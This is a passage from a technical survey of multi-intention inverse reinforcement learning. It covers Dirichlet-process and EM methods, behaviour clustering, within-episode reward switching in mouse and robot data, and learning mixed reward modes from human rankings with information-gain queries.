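To sort a real demonstration, the learner multiplies each of these probabilities by the likelihood of the demonstration under the mode in question. Suppose six demonstrations belong to mode A, which goes left 90% of the time, and three to mode B, which goes left 20% of the time. A tenth arrives, and κ = 1. A new mode could have any probability p of going left, all equally plausible, so its likelihood is an average over p. For LRLR this is the average of p²(1 − p)², or 1/30. The results for three possible demonstrations are:

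| Tenth demonstration | Joins A | Joins B | Opens a new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| LLLL | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| LRLR | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| LRLRLRLR | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Averaging over p prevents the endless splitting that maximum likelihood encourages. A new mode fitted to LLLL alone would always go left and give it a probability of 1. Averaged over all values of p, that probability is only 0.2. Mode A gives LLLL a probability of 0.66 and already has six members, so LLLL is much more likely to belong to mode A. The alternating demonstration fits neither mode well, and the case for a new mode grows as the pattern continues.

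The process still favours some numbers of modes over others, although the data can override this preference. For N demonstrations, the prior expected number of modes is the sum of κ/(κ + i − 1) over i = 1, …, N. With κ = 1, this gives 5.2 modes for 100 demonstrations and 7.5 for 1,000, and a larger κ raises both figures.

### Choi and Kim's sampler

Choi and Kim add this process to Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best reward. Their base distribution gives each reward weight an independent prior, such as a normal distribution, and their likelihood is the step-by-step Boltzmann model. As in most EM methods, each demonstration has a single reward from start to finish.

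The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so they draw samples from it by repeating two kinds of move. One of them reassigns demonstrations. For each demonstration, the sampler proposes a mode using the restaurant probabilities, and if the proposed mode is new, it draws a reward for it from the base distribution. It then accepts the proposal with probability

min{1, P(ξ | proposed reward) / P(ξ | current reward)}.

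In the example with the forks, it would always accept moving LRLR from mode A to mode B, but would accept the reverse move only 32% of the time. A mode disappears when it loses its last demonstration.

The other kind of move changes the rewards. The sampler shifts each reward a little in the direction that makes its demonstrations more probable, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the result. It converged much faster than EM in Choi and Kim's timing test because it never has to solve a full IRL problem. Each sample has its own number of modes, so the variation across samples shows how uncertain that number is.

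Choi and Kim tested their Dirichlet process method on an 8 × 8 grid divided into 2 × 2 blocks, each with its own reward weight. They generated three random rewards and demonstrations of 40 steps. With few demonstrations, neither their method nor EM did better than fitting a separate reward to each demonstration. With more demonstrations, both improved, and their method did better than EM whether EM was allowed three, six or nine modes.

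On the simulated highway, the method found 3.1 to 3.3 groups, depending on the prior, and lost about 0.35 in value. Learning a separate reward for each drive lost 0.52. EM with the correct number of modes did much worse than learning separate rewards.

The model also allows a new demonstration to have an aim not seen before. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues averaged the known rewards, weighting each by how well it explained the new demonstration. Choi and Kim add a reward fitted to the new demonstration alone, with a weight proportional to κ. This somewhat overestimates the probability that the aim is new, because the added reward is the best fit to the demonstration instead of an average over plausible rewards. The method still worked well in the highway test, with a loss of about 0.3 on new demonstrations, compared with 0.82 for EM with six modes.

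### Adding modes during EM

Rajasekaran and colleagues combine the restaurant process with EM. In each round, they compute the responsibilities of the existing modes and of one new mode with a random reward. They then resample the responsibilities, which removes modes with very little probability, and take one gradient step on each remaining reward instead of refitting it completely. On a grid like Choi and Kim's, with one demonstration for each of three rewards, their method took 7 rounds on average to find the right number of modes, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's.

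With the aggressive and evasive drivers, the method began with many clusters and reduced them to the correct two in fewer than 20 rounds. Starting with extra clusters helped it escape the bad solutions that trapped EM with K = 2. Rajasekaran and colleagues used κ = 3 and got similar results up to κ = 10. With 50 demonstrations and κ = 3, the expected number of modes under the process alone is about nine, so the data outweighed the prior.

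In a more realistic test, Rajasekaran and colleagues used a robot simulator to generate 25 drives in each style. They expected two clusters but got five, containing 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The two large clusters matched the two styles, and they attribute the other three to inconsistent behaviour by the controller that produced the drives. Keeping odd drives separate from the main rewards is useful, but a user who took the number of clusters as the number of aims would have counted three too many.

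These methods write each reward as a weighted sum of known features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with a neural network. A shared part of the network turns the description of a state into learned features, and each mode has its own small output layer that turns these features into a reward. Each new mode adds an output layer and can reuse the features already learned from the others.

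They compare two ways of assigning a demonstration to a mode. One computes the responsibilities of all the modes, including a possible new one, and draws a mode from them. The other proposes a mode and accepts or rejects it, as Choi and Kim do. Computing all the responsibilities took longer per round but needed fewer rounds, finished sooner overall and gave slightly better results.

Besides Choi and Kim's grid, the tests used two 32 × 32 worlds in which the reward is not a weighted sum of the given features. In one, the reward depends on the distances to objects of particular colours. In the other, each cell has one of two colours, and the reward depends on whether exactly four or exactly five cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block have the first colour. The network lost less value than EM or Choi and Kim's method, and the gap was largest in these two worlds.

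Bighashdel and colleagues also measured directly how a wrong K affects performance. In the two-colour world, they varied the true number of rewards from one to six and compared their method with versions of it fixed at two or five modes. The fixed versions did worse when the true number differed from theirs, while the adaptive method was much less sensitive to the true number. However, it was sensitive to κ, and performed best with values between 0.5 and 1. Lower values produced too few modes and higher values too many, and both increased the loss. Rajasekaran and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked, but they used easier data with only two very different styles.

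### Clustering the behaviour before learning rewards

All of these methods compute how probable a demonstration is under each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation for robots with continuous movements. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that a Dirichlet-process sampler with a planner inside it would need about 50 hours for a single round on 30,000 recorded steps. Their own method, CoMI-IRL, first groups demonstrations by how similar they look, then infers a reward for each group.

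A neural network first turns each trajectory into a vector. It learns to do this by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The trajectory goes through the network twice, with different units switched off at random, and comes out as two slightly different vectors, z and z′. Training reduces the loss

−log [exp(sim(z, z′)/ρ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z_k)/ρ)],

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ρ is a constant, and the sum runs over z′ and the vectors of the other trajectories in the batch. This pulls the two versions of a trajectory together and pushes different trajectories apart. Further terms pull short segments of a trajectory towards each other and towards the whole. These terms matter a great deal. Without them, the clustering score on a simulated robot arm fell from 0.83 to 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match with the true modes.

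CoMI-IRL next links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in a graph. If the graph has separate, unconnected parts, these become the clusters. Otherwise, the Leiden algorithm looks for groups with more links inside them than expected by chance. Its settings affect how many groups it finds, so CoMI-IRL tries many settings and keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly. It then learns a separate reward for each cluster with an ordinary IRL method, either GAIL or the closely related AIRL.

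Mone and colleagues compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a method based on InfoGAIL that needs a value for K and a few labelled demonstrations. They used five simulated robots and 100 demonstrations from a trained policy for each mode. To make K too small, they removed the labels for some modes but kept the unlabelled demonstrations. To make it too large, they duplicated labels. The table gives the same clustering score as above, with the correct K for Ess-InfoGAIL in bold.

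| Robot | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 0.53 | **0.68** | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pushing arm | 0.74 | **0.90** | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Two-legged walker | **0.45** | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| One-legged hopper | **1.00** | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Running cheetah | **0.76** | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct K on every robot, but even then it matched CoMI-IRL only on the hopper. Unlike EM, it has to use all the modes it is given, so extra modes split real groups instead of staying empty. CoMI-IRL's rewards were also closer to the true ones on every robot except the reaching arm.

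The neural network may not always be necessary. Graph clustering on the raw trajectories gave a perfect score for the pushing arm and the hopper, and 0.90 for the cheetah. On the four robots where CoMI-IRL's rewards were closest to the truth, the rewards learned from these simpler clusters were not significantly worse. The network improved the clustering most on the reaching arm, where the score without it was 0.01.

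Because the rewards are separate, CoMI-IRL can add new behaviour without relearning the old rewards. Mone and colleagues trained it on some of the modes, then added demonstrations of the others. They retrained the network briefly on old and new data, with a penalty for moving the old vectors. New demonstrations close to an old cluster joined it, and the others formed new clusters with new rewards.

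On the two arms, this gave the same number of clusters as training on everything at once. On the other three robots, it gave four or five clusters instead of three, mostly without hurting performance. The procedure reuses the earlier number of clusters when it sorts the old demonstrations again, so a mistake in the original count is likely to persist.

### Similar behaviour and similar aims

CoMI-IRL assumes that people with the same aim behave alike and that people with different aims behave differently. The first assumption fails for the reaching arm. The arm had six targets and therefore six rewards, but CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target, so it is the same for both elbow positions.

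Splitting the data in this way made the individual rewards worse. Their distance from the true reward, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with K = 6. Each reward had learned to penalise the other elbow position. When Mone and colleagues combined the rewards for both positions by taking the higher value at each point, the distance fell to 0.54, the best result of any method. But combining them requires knowing which clusters share a target, which the clustering does not show.

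Fitting a mixture by likelihood provides no such reason to split a mode. In the earlier obstacle example, one reward that values both sides equally gives each route a probability of about one half. Two equally weighted rewards, one for each route, give the same probabilities. Adding the second mode therefore doesn't improve the likelihood, even though a method that compares behaviour would find two clearly separate groups.

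Whether the split is a mistake depends on what the rewards are for. Mone and colleagues count a different strategy as a different mode, and their twelve clusters let a user choose the elbow position, which Ess-InfoGAIL did not allow. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) also models different ways of doing one job as different rewards. In its example, workers sort onions using two techniques, one faster but less accurate. The techniques produce different results, so an employer could reasonably prefer one, while the elbow position matters only if something is in the way.

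The number of modes also depends on how complex each reward can be. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Michini and How (2012), splits demonstrations into small groups so that a simple reward can explain each one. A more flexible reward could explain several of these groups.

The opposite failure is to group different aims together because they produce similar behaviour, as with the drivers who share a road until their exits. A likelihood can separate these drivers by their exits alone, but a measure of overall similarity may put them all in one cluster, and a single reward fitted to that cluster would mix their destinations. The robot tests provide little evidence about this risk because most of their modes were very different movements, such as running forwards, running backwards and standing still.

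Merging two aims into one cluster is also harder to repair than splitting one aim across two clusters. One can detect a split by fitting a single reward to both clusters and checking whether it explains them about as well as two separate rewards do. If a cluster contains two aims, its reward may still look like a reasonable summary of the data, and no later step of CoMI-IRL would divide the cluster.

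## When the aim changes within an episode

Sorting whole demonstrations, with EM or by similarity, assumes that the demonstrator keeps one aim throughout each demonstration. A thirsty mouse that drinks and then heads home has two aims in one recording.

EM can go wrong if the driver in the earlier example changes her aim partway through a drive. At each fork, she goes left with probability 0.9 in mode 1 and 0.2 in mode 2. Suppose she passes eight forks and changes her aim halfway, producing LLLLRRRR. This sequence has probability 0.000066 under mode 1 and 0.00066 under mode 2. If the modes start with equal weights, EM assigns the whole drive, including the four left turns, to mode 2 with weight 91%. The next refit then moves mode 2's probability of going left towards 0.5.

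### A hidden mode at every step

To handle changes of aim within an episode, the model gives each step t its own hidden mode, m_t. The learner then has to infer when the mode switches as well as what each reward function is. It also needs a rule for how modes follow one another, because otherwise it would treat every odd action as a change of aim.

The simplest rule is a Markov chain, in which the next mode depends only on the current one. Let Λ(k, m) be the probability of moving from mode k to mode m. Suppose the driver keeps her aim with probability 0.9 at each fork. Then one sequence of modes, four steps in mode 1 followed by four in mode 2, alone contributes 0.0071 to the probability of LLLLRRRR, which is about twenty times the probability of LLLLRRRR under the mixture over whole drives.

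With K modes and T steps there are K^T possible sequences, far too many to list. The Baum-Welch algorithm, a form of EM for such chains, gets the responsibilities from one pass forwards and one backwards through the recording:

F_t(m) = π_m(a_t | s_t) Σ F_{t−1}(k) Λ(k, m), summed over the previous mode k,

B_t(m) = Σ Λ(m, k) π_k(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1}) B_{t+1}(k), summed over the next mode k.

F covers everything up to step t and B covers everything after it, so the responsibility of mode m for step t is proportional to F_t(m) B_t(m). As before, the probabilities of the next states cancel. In the drive LLRLL, mode 1's responsibility for the right turn is only 0.11 when that turn is considered alone. The left turns on either side raise it to 0.79, so the algorithm treats the right turn as a probable slip. The related Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of modes, which divides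 the recording into segments.

### Switches that depend on the place

In a plain Markov chain over reward functions, the chance of switching from one to another is the same in every state. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let this chance depend on the state. One of their examples is a driver on the way to lunch who leaves the highway because a toll has come into effect. Different stretches of the trip are consistent with different reward functions, and no single one explains the whole trip.

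The learner can estimate a separate switching probability for every state the demonstrators visited, or it can make the probability a logistic function of the state's observed features, such as traffic speed. The second option has far fewer parameters to estimate and also applies to states that no demonstrator visited. In a simulated grid with barriers, Nguyen and colleagues removed every demonstration that passed through one of the barriers, and the method still accurately predicted switching at that barrier.

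They then used GPS records of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, on a map of 193 road segments. With two modes, the method found one reward for driving directly to the destination and another for a detour along two particular roads. Drivers in the detour mode tended to stay in it while traffic was slow and to leave it once they could drive fast. EM on whole trajectories, which is the same method with switching turned off, learned two versions of the direct reward and missed the detour. The drivers' real intentions are unknown, but the recordings had a higher likelihood under the method with switching.

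### Drifting weights or sudden switches

Hunger and fatigue build up slowly, which suggests a reward that changes gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a fixed score:

r_t(s) = Σ c_k(t) u_k(s), summed over the goal maps u_k.

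Each weight follows a random walk, c_k(t) = c_k(t − 1) + noise, and the variance of the noise controls how fast the weight can drift. At any moment the animal maximises a weighted combination of the maps, so dynamic IRL has no hidden mode to infer.

Ashwood and colleagues applied dynamic IRL to recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues of mice moving freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth is a branching tree of 127 nodes with the entrance at one end. Ten of the mice were thirsty and had a water port at the tip of one branch. For these mice, dynamic IRL found a water map and a home map. The water port was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For ten other mice, which were not thirsty and had no water port, it found a home map and a map with reward almost everywhere else, which Ashwood and colleagues call "explore".

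All the recordings share the same weight curves, so the behaviour in them has to unfold in roughly the same way. Ashwood and colleagues first used clustering to pick out about 200 similar short runs. Sharing the curves also makes it hard to tell drift from switching, because if each mouse changed its aim abruptly but at a different moment, the best shared curve would still be smooth.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argue that the aim switches suddenly. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), combines the Markov chain with a fast way to refit the rewards. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the difference between two actions' Q values equals the difference between their log probabilities. The frequencies of the observed actions therefore give a set of linear equations for the rewards,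 which the learner can solve directly instead of planning again for every candidate reward.

On similar short runs by the thirsty mice, HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL. It found two modes. In the "thirsty" mode the mice go straight to the water, and in the "tired" mode they go back to the entrance. Averaged over 200 runs, the probability of the thirsty mode falls gradually, even though the model allows only sudden switches within a run.

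Zhu and colleagues take the better predictions as evidence that aims change in steps. However, in their simulated gridworld, HIQL already outperformed dynamic IRL when both had only one reward, so some of its advantage comes from the way it fits rewards. Another result from the same test is better evidence for switching. The simulated agent sometimes gave up on its goal and turned back, and HIQL closely matched how the probability of this changed over time. Dynamic IRL's estimate was too high early on and too low after the eighth step, and letting its weights drift faster made little difference.

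### Rewards with a short memory

The water port gave a mouse water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk there has reason to leave, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere has reason to be there. A reward that depends only on the mouse's current location cannot distinguish these two cases.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method that lets the reward depend on the last L locations. As in the taxi model, the chance of switching modes depends on both the current state and the current mode. In a simulation with a water port that gives a reward once per visit, only the version with both state-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards (L = 2) recovered the true rewards accurately.

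Ke and colleagues cut the labyrinth recordings of the ten thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, about 25 times as long as the earlier runs, without selecting similar ones. They found three modes, which they named water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.7 for arriving there and 0.4 for staying, which fits the 90-second rule. Water segments usually ended with a visit to the port. The versions with a shorter memory or a fixed chance of switching produced many rapid switches, and some of their water segments never reached the port.

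A longer memory predicted the mice's behaviour even better but took longer to fit, because SWIRL treats each sequence of recent locations as a separate state, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step added. Fitting took 15 to 30 minutes with L = 2 and two to three hours with L = 4. A longer memory does not always improve predictions. For mice wandering in an empty arena, where each "state" was a type of movement such as sniffing or grooming, L = 1 gave better predictions than L = 2.

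### A network that summarises the history

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* replaces both the chain and the fixed window with a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the trajectory at each step. From this summary the network produces a weight g_t(m) for each mode, and the weights add up to one. The method, PRISM, computes the responsibility of mode m for step t as

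z_tm = g_t(m) π_m(a_t | s_t) / Σ g_t(k) π_k(a_t | s_t), summed over all modes k.

This is the E step for whole demonstrations, with g_t(m) replacing the mixing weight α_m and a single action replacing the full trajectory. At the only right turn in LLRLL, a network that gives mode 1 a weight of 0.9 produces a responsibility of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08) = 0.53 for mode 1. The later left turns cannot raise this figure because the network runs only forwards in time, whereas Baum-Welch also uses later steps.

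The M step maximises

Σ Σ z_tm log g_t(m) + Σ Σ z_tm log π_m(a_t | s_t), with both double sums over steps and modes.

Only the first part involves the network, so the learner can train the network separately. The second part splits into one weighted IRL problem for each mode, as in EM on whole demonstrations. PRISM solves these problems with the same linear equations as HIQL.

The E step also takes less computation than it would with a Markov chain, where each of the K modes at one step can follow any of the K modes at the step before, giving K² combinations per step. In PRISM, the modes at different steps are independent given the observed history, so each step needs only K products. The reduction is small with three modes. On the labyrinth data, the E step took 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second round, and fitting rewards took nearly all the rest. More usefully, PRISM can use a long history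 without multiplying the number of states.

The formula does not make a mode persist, so the network has to learn persistence from the data. In the labyrinth test, PRISM also needed two penalties on rapid changes in the weights g_t(m).

### A frustrated agent

The first test of PRISM uses a 5 × 5 grid in which a simulated agent heads for a goal and runs into barriers. Each barrier may make the agent switch between two aims, with a probability that depends on a hidden count of the barriers hit since the last switch. The probability is 15% at the first barrier and rises by 15 percentage points with each further one, up to 90%. A Markov chain over the two aims cannot represent this, because its state does not include the count.

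PRISM predicted held-out trajectories best, and HIQL did almost as well. The table shows the error in the value of the recovered policies, averaged over five splits of 1,024 trajectories, with the spread after the ±.

| Method | Going to the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two modes | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL, two modes | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One reward, same linear equations | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

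The paper reports that PRISM has the lowest error for both aims, but in its table the single reward has a lower error for the goal. PRISM does have the lowest error for giving up, by a margin about as large as the spread. Counting barriers therefore helps only modestly, even in a task designed to require it.

### The labyrinth again

PRISM's second test used the same 238 labyrinth trajectories as SWIRL. With three modes, PRISM had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with L = 2. If these are natural logarithms per step, the typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual move was 0.52 for PRISM and 0.48 for SWIRL. The modes were again water, home and exploration.

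The two scores may not be comparable, because in this test the input to PRISM's network at each step includes the action taken at that step. Suppose that, at a fork, the network gives all the weight to mode 1 whenever the driver goes left and to mode 2 whenever she goes right. Left then scores 0.9 and right scores 0.8, which add up to 1.7, although the probabilities of the two turns should add up to 1. A held-out score computed with such weights would be too high. SWIRL avoids this problem because it predicts each action from earlier steps and the current state. The comparison also leaves out the versions of SWIRL with a longer memory, which had predicted the mice's behaviour better than the L = 2 version.

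SWIRL and PRISM handle history differently, so their agreement on three modes is more informative than the difference in their scores. The agreement is still limited evidence, because both methods were applied to the same ten mice and used K = 3 for their main results. The PRISM paper says dynamic IRL found the same modes too, but dynamic IRL found only water and home for the thirsty mice.

### Phases of a robot's task

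The third test uses BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. PRISM needs a finite list of states, so a pretrained image network turns each camera frame into a vector, and k-means then sorts the vectors into 2,048 groups. The arm's movements become 32 types of action.

With four modes, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that its developers named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The boundaries between phases looked consistent across objects and settings. However, the test had no true labels to check them against, and it compared versions of PRISM only with one another.

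These phases also differ in kind from modes such as thirst and fatigue. Somebody who reaches for a cup, grips it and carries it to a shelf may have had one aim throughout, in which case the "rewards" for the phases are steps in a single plan. The distinction makes no difference when predicting the next movement, but it matters for a robot that has to act on these rewards, because carrying is useless until the gripper holds something.

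### Choosing the number of modes and naming them

All of these methods need the number of modes, K, in advance, and held-out likelihood does not determine it. On BridgeData V2, PRISM's score rose from −1.81 with two modes to −0.82 with six, but its developers chose four because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. The labyrinth score also improved beyond K = 3, from −0.65 to −0.59 with four modes and −0.52 with six. When Ke and colleagues tried a fourth mode in the labyrinth, SWIRL split exploration into two similar rewards. HIQL's two modes for the thirsty mice were chosen with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. For another task, the criterion allowed either two or three modes, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically.

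A Dirichlet process could determine K, but its basic form does not favour staying in the same mode from one step to the next. Zhu and colleagues point out that it tends to create redundant modes and switch rapidly among them. A "sticky" version corrects this but requires a lot of computation.

Researchers name the modes after looking at the fitted rewards. Zhu and colleagues call the mode that leads to the labyrinth's entrance "tired", and Ke and colleagues call a similar mode "home". A researcher cannot tell from the movements alone whether a mouse is tired, has drunk enough or prefers the entrance for some other reason. An independent measurement can help. For the mice in the empty arena, Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL's five rewards with recorded levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.40 for two of the modes and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the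 other three, so most of the names are still based only on behaviour.

### Known dynamics and discrete states

To compute Q_m, the learner has to know where each action leads. This is known for a maze or a road map, but for the robot arm PRISM had to estimate it from the grouped camera frames. Grouping loses the fine differences in position that delicate handling requires. HIQL has a variant that works without a model of the dynamics. Zhu and colleagues used this variant for nine mice choosing between two water spouts, with the last three choices and their outcomes as the state. PRISM's developers propose extending their method in a similar way.

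Rewards are still hard to recover from continuous movement, even with methods that describe the behaviour well. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models freely moving mice as combinations of recurring patterns whose weights change over time. Turning those weights into rewards requires a value for every state, which the method can compute only when the states are discrete, so its tests of reward recovery on mice are limited to the maze.

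Each method also computes the policy for the current reward as if that reward would last, so none can represent a mouse that stops for water now because it expects to be thirsty later.

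## Learning reward modes from rankings, comparisons and demonstrations

Demonstrations do not always show what people want, partly because steering a robot arm with many joints is hard. People can usually judge finished trajectories more reliably than they can demonstrate what they want, and the learner can choose which trajectories to show them. Myers and colleagues therefore learn reward modes from rankings alone.

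A ranking can also carry more information than a pairwise comparison. A comparison gives at most one bit, whereas ranking six trajectories can give up to 9.5 bits because they have 720 possible orders.

### One mode for each ranking

Each query Q shows K trajectories to one person, who ranks them. Let θ stand for everything the learner has to find, namely the feature weights ω₁ to ω_M and the mixing weights α₁ to α_M. Substituting the linear reward into the Plackett-Luce formula gives the probability of a ranking x that puts the trajectories in the order ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K:

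P(x | Q, θ) = Σ α_m Π exp(ω_m · Φ(ξᵢ)) / [exp(ω_m · Φ(ξᵢ)) + … + exp(ω_m · Φ(ξ_K))],

where the sum runs over the modes m = 1, …, M and the product over the positions i = 1, …, K.

The product is inside the sum, so a single mode has to account for the whole ranking. If someone ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom, the learner can infer that the same mode prefers top to middle and middle to bottom. It could not infer this from two separate comparisons by unknown people.

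After T answers, Bayes' rule gives the learner's belief:

P(θ | x₁, …, x_T) ∝ P(θ) Π P(x_t | Q_t, θ), with the product over answers t = 1, …, T.

This belief has no simple closed form, so Myers and colleagues represent it by 100 samples, which they draw with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Like Choi and Kim's sampler, it proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one. Here it adds a little noise to θ to get θ′, and accepts the change with probability

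min{1, P(θ′ | x₁, …, x_T) / P(θ | x₁, …, x_T)}.

The unknown constant in Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio. After enough steps, the algorithm visits each region approximately in proportion to its posterior probability.

With several modes, the sampler can need a very large number of steps. Suppose two equally common modes have weights ω₁ and ω₂ on a single feature, whose value is 50 for trajectory A and −50 for trajectory B. A is chosen over B in one answer and B over A in another. If ω₁ is clearly positive and ω₂ clearly negative, or the reverse, each answer has a probability of about one half. If both weights clearly have the same sign, one of the answers is almost impossible. The belief therefore has two peaks with very little between them, and a single chain of samples can spend a long time on one before it reaches the other. Myers and colleagues instead run 100 separate chains for 200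 steps each and keep only the last value from each. In a small test on this example, separate chains covered the peaks much more evenly than one long chain.

### Choosing the next ranking

Rankings take time, so the learner asks for the one that it expects to be most informative. The expected information gain of a query is

I(x; θ | Q) = H(x | Q) − E[H(x | Q, θ)],

where H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits, and the expectation is over the learner's current belief about θ. The first term is large when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the answer would be unpredictable even to someone who knew all the rewards and weights. A good query has a high first term and a low second one.

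Suppose the robot in the invented household considers two explanations equally likely. Either half the members rank the shelves top, middle, bottom and half rank them bottom, middle, top, or everyone is indifferent and answers at random. A question about any two shelves has a 50-50 answer under both explanations, so its information gain is zero. Asking for a ranking of all three shelves is more useful because a divided household produces only two of the six possible orders, while random answers produce all six equally often. If the answer is one of those two orders, the probability that the household is divided rises from 50% to 75%. Any other order rules out a divided household. The expected information gain from the ranking is 0.46 bits.

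If the robot already knew that the household was evenly divided in this way, it would learn nothing from another ranking by a random member, even though it could not predict that ranking.

An older criterion, volume removal, considers only how unpredictable the answer is. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that this criterion gives the highest possible score to a query whose trajectories are all identical, because the answer is completely unpredictable, even though it is useless. Information gain gives such a query the lowest possible score. With a single reward, the second term of information gain measures how unsure the person is, so maximizing information gain avoids choices between nearly equal options. In user studies with a single reward, participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly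 easier to answer.

Finding the best ranking query exactly is impractical because 1,000 trajectories give about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ different sets of six. Myers and colleagues instead use their 100 samples to estimate information gain and search by simulated annealing, starting with a random set and swapping one trajectory at a time. The search sometimes accepts a worse set, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. The method is also greedy, optimising only one query at a time, and they note that this can be far from optimal in unfavourable cases.

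### Tests with simulated users

The experiments use two sets of trajectories. The first comes from LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Myers and colleagues trained policies for 10 random rewards and recorded 100 flights with each. Eight features describe a flight, including its length, its final distance from the pad and its final vertical speed. The second set contains 351 recordings of a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with one arm, putting a banana on a shelf. They cover three shelves, three speeds, three ways of gripping the banana and thirteen positions on the shelf. Thirteen features describe these choices and whether anything fell off.

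To check whether one reward would be enough, Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of users with random rewards and mixing weights. Each pair answered 15 random queries of six trajectories each. The squared error of the learned weights fell with more answers when the model had two modes, but with one mode the median error did not fall and the average rose erratically.

Part of this difference comes from how the test measures error. For the one-mode model, the test adds the squared distances from the learned reward to each of the two true rewards. The best single reward is halfway between them and still has an error of ½‖ω₁ − ω₂‖², which averages 8 for rewards drawn from the Gaussian prior with eight features. The test therefore shows that two modes can be learned from 15 rankings, but the one-mode model would have failed it however well it learned.

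Predicting new rankings is a fairer test. Myers and colleagues ran this test on data from their user studies, fitting two modes to 15 random queries and predicting the rankings for 10 others. The single-reward baseline summed the features of each user's first choices and scaled the result to a fixed length.

| Data | Log-likelihood, one reward | Log-likelihood, two modes |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | −8.23 | −5.91 |
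| Fetch | −5.21 | −4.70 |

The difference was highly significant for LunarLander but not for Fetch (p = 0.11). If these scores are natural logarithms per ranking, guessing at random among the 720 orders would score −6.58. On that assumption, the two-mode model gave the actual ranking about twice the probability of a random guess on LunarLander and about 6.5 times on Fetch. These are modest predictions, which is understandable after 15 answers. The baseline is also crude, and on LunarLander it scored below random guessing. A Plackett-Luce model with one reward would have been a stronger competitor.

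To test active querying, Myers and colleagues simulated 75 new pairs of users and compared information gain with random queries and volume removal. On LunarLander, information gain produced significantly lower errors in the learned weights than either alternative, and volume removal did worse than random queries. On Fetch, the differences in these errors were not significant. Information gain still predicted new rankings significantly better on both LunarLander and Fetch. To predict equally well on LunarLander, it needed about 35% less data than random queries and about 60% less than volume removal. On Fetch, it needed about 25% less than either.

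Better predictions also led to better policies. Myers and colleagues trained a LunarLander policy on each of the 150 learned rewards and scored it with the corresponding true reward. Policies trained on rewards learned from information-gain queries scored significantly higher than those from random queries, although scores varied widely because some rewards allow much higher totals than others. They did not repeat this test on the Fetch robot, where training a policy by trial and error would have been unsafe.

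### Tests with people

In the LunarLander study, 24 participants ranked flights according to one of two instructions: land softly on the pad, or stay in the air as long as possible. The first appeared with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.4, and the instructions were hidden from the learner. Each participant therefore supplied rankings for both modes, but neither mode was the participant's own preference.

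The Fetch study is closer to a real disagreement. Its 26 participants worked in 13 pairs and ranked videos of the robot by their own preferences about the shelves. Each query went at random to one member of the pair, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In both studies, the learner received 15 answers to queries chosen by information gain and 15 answers to random queries, in random order. Its predictions were tested on ten more random queries.

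| Test | Who answered | Data saved compared with random queries |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, simulated | 75 simulated pairs | about 35% |
| Fetch, simulated | 75 simulated pairs | about 25% |
| LunarLander, people | 24 participants | about 35% |
| Fetch, people | 13 pairs of participants | about 10% |

With real participants, active querying learned significantly faster on both tasks. On LunarLander, it needed only 9 or 10 rankings to match 15 random ones. On Fetch, most of the advantage came early, and the two methods were about equally good after 15 queries. Myers and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since its trajectories differ in only a few ways. Using 10% fewer rankings saves about one or two out of 15, so active selection matters less when almost any set of trajectories is informative.

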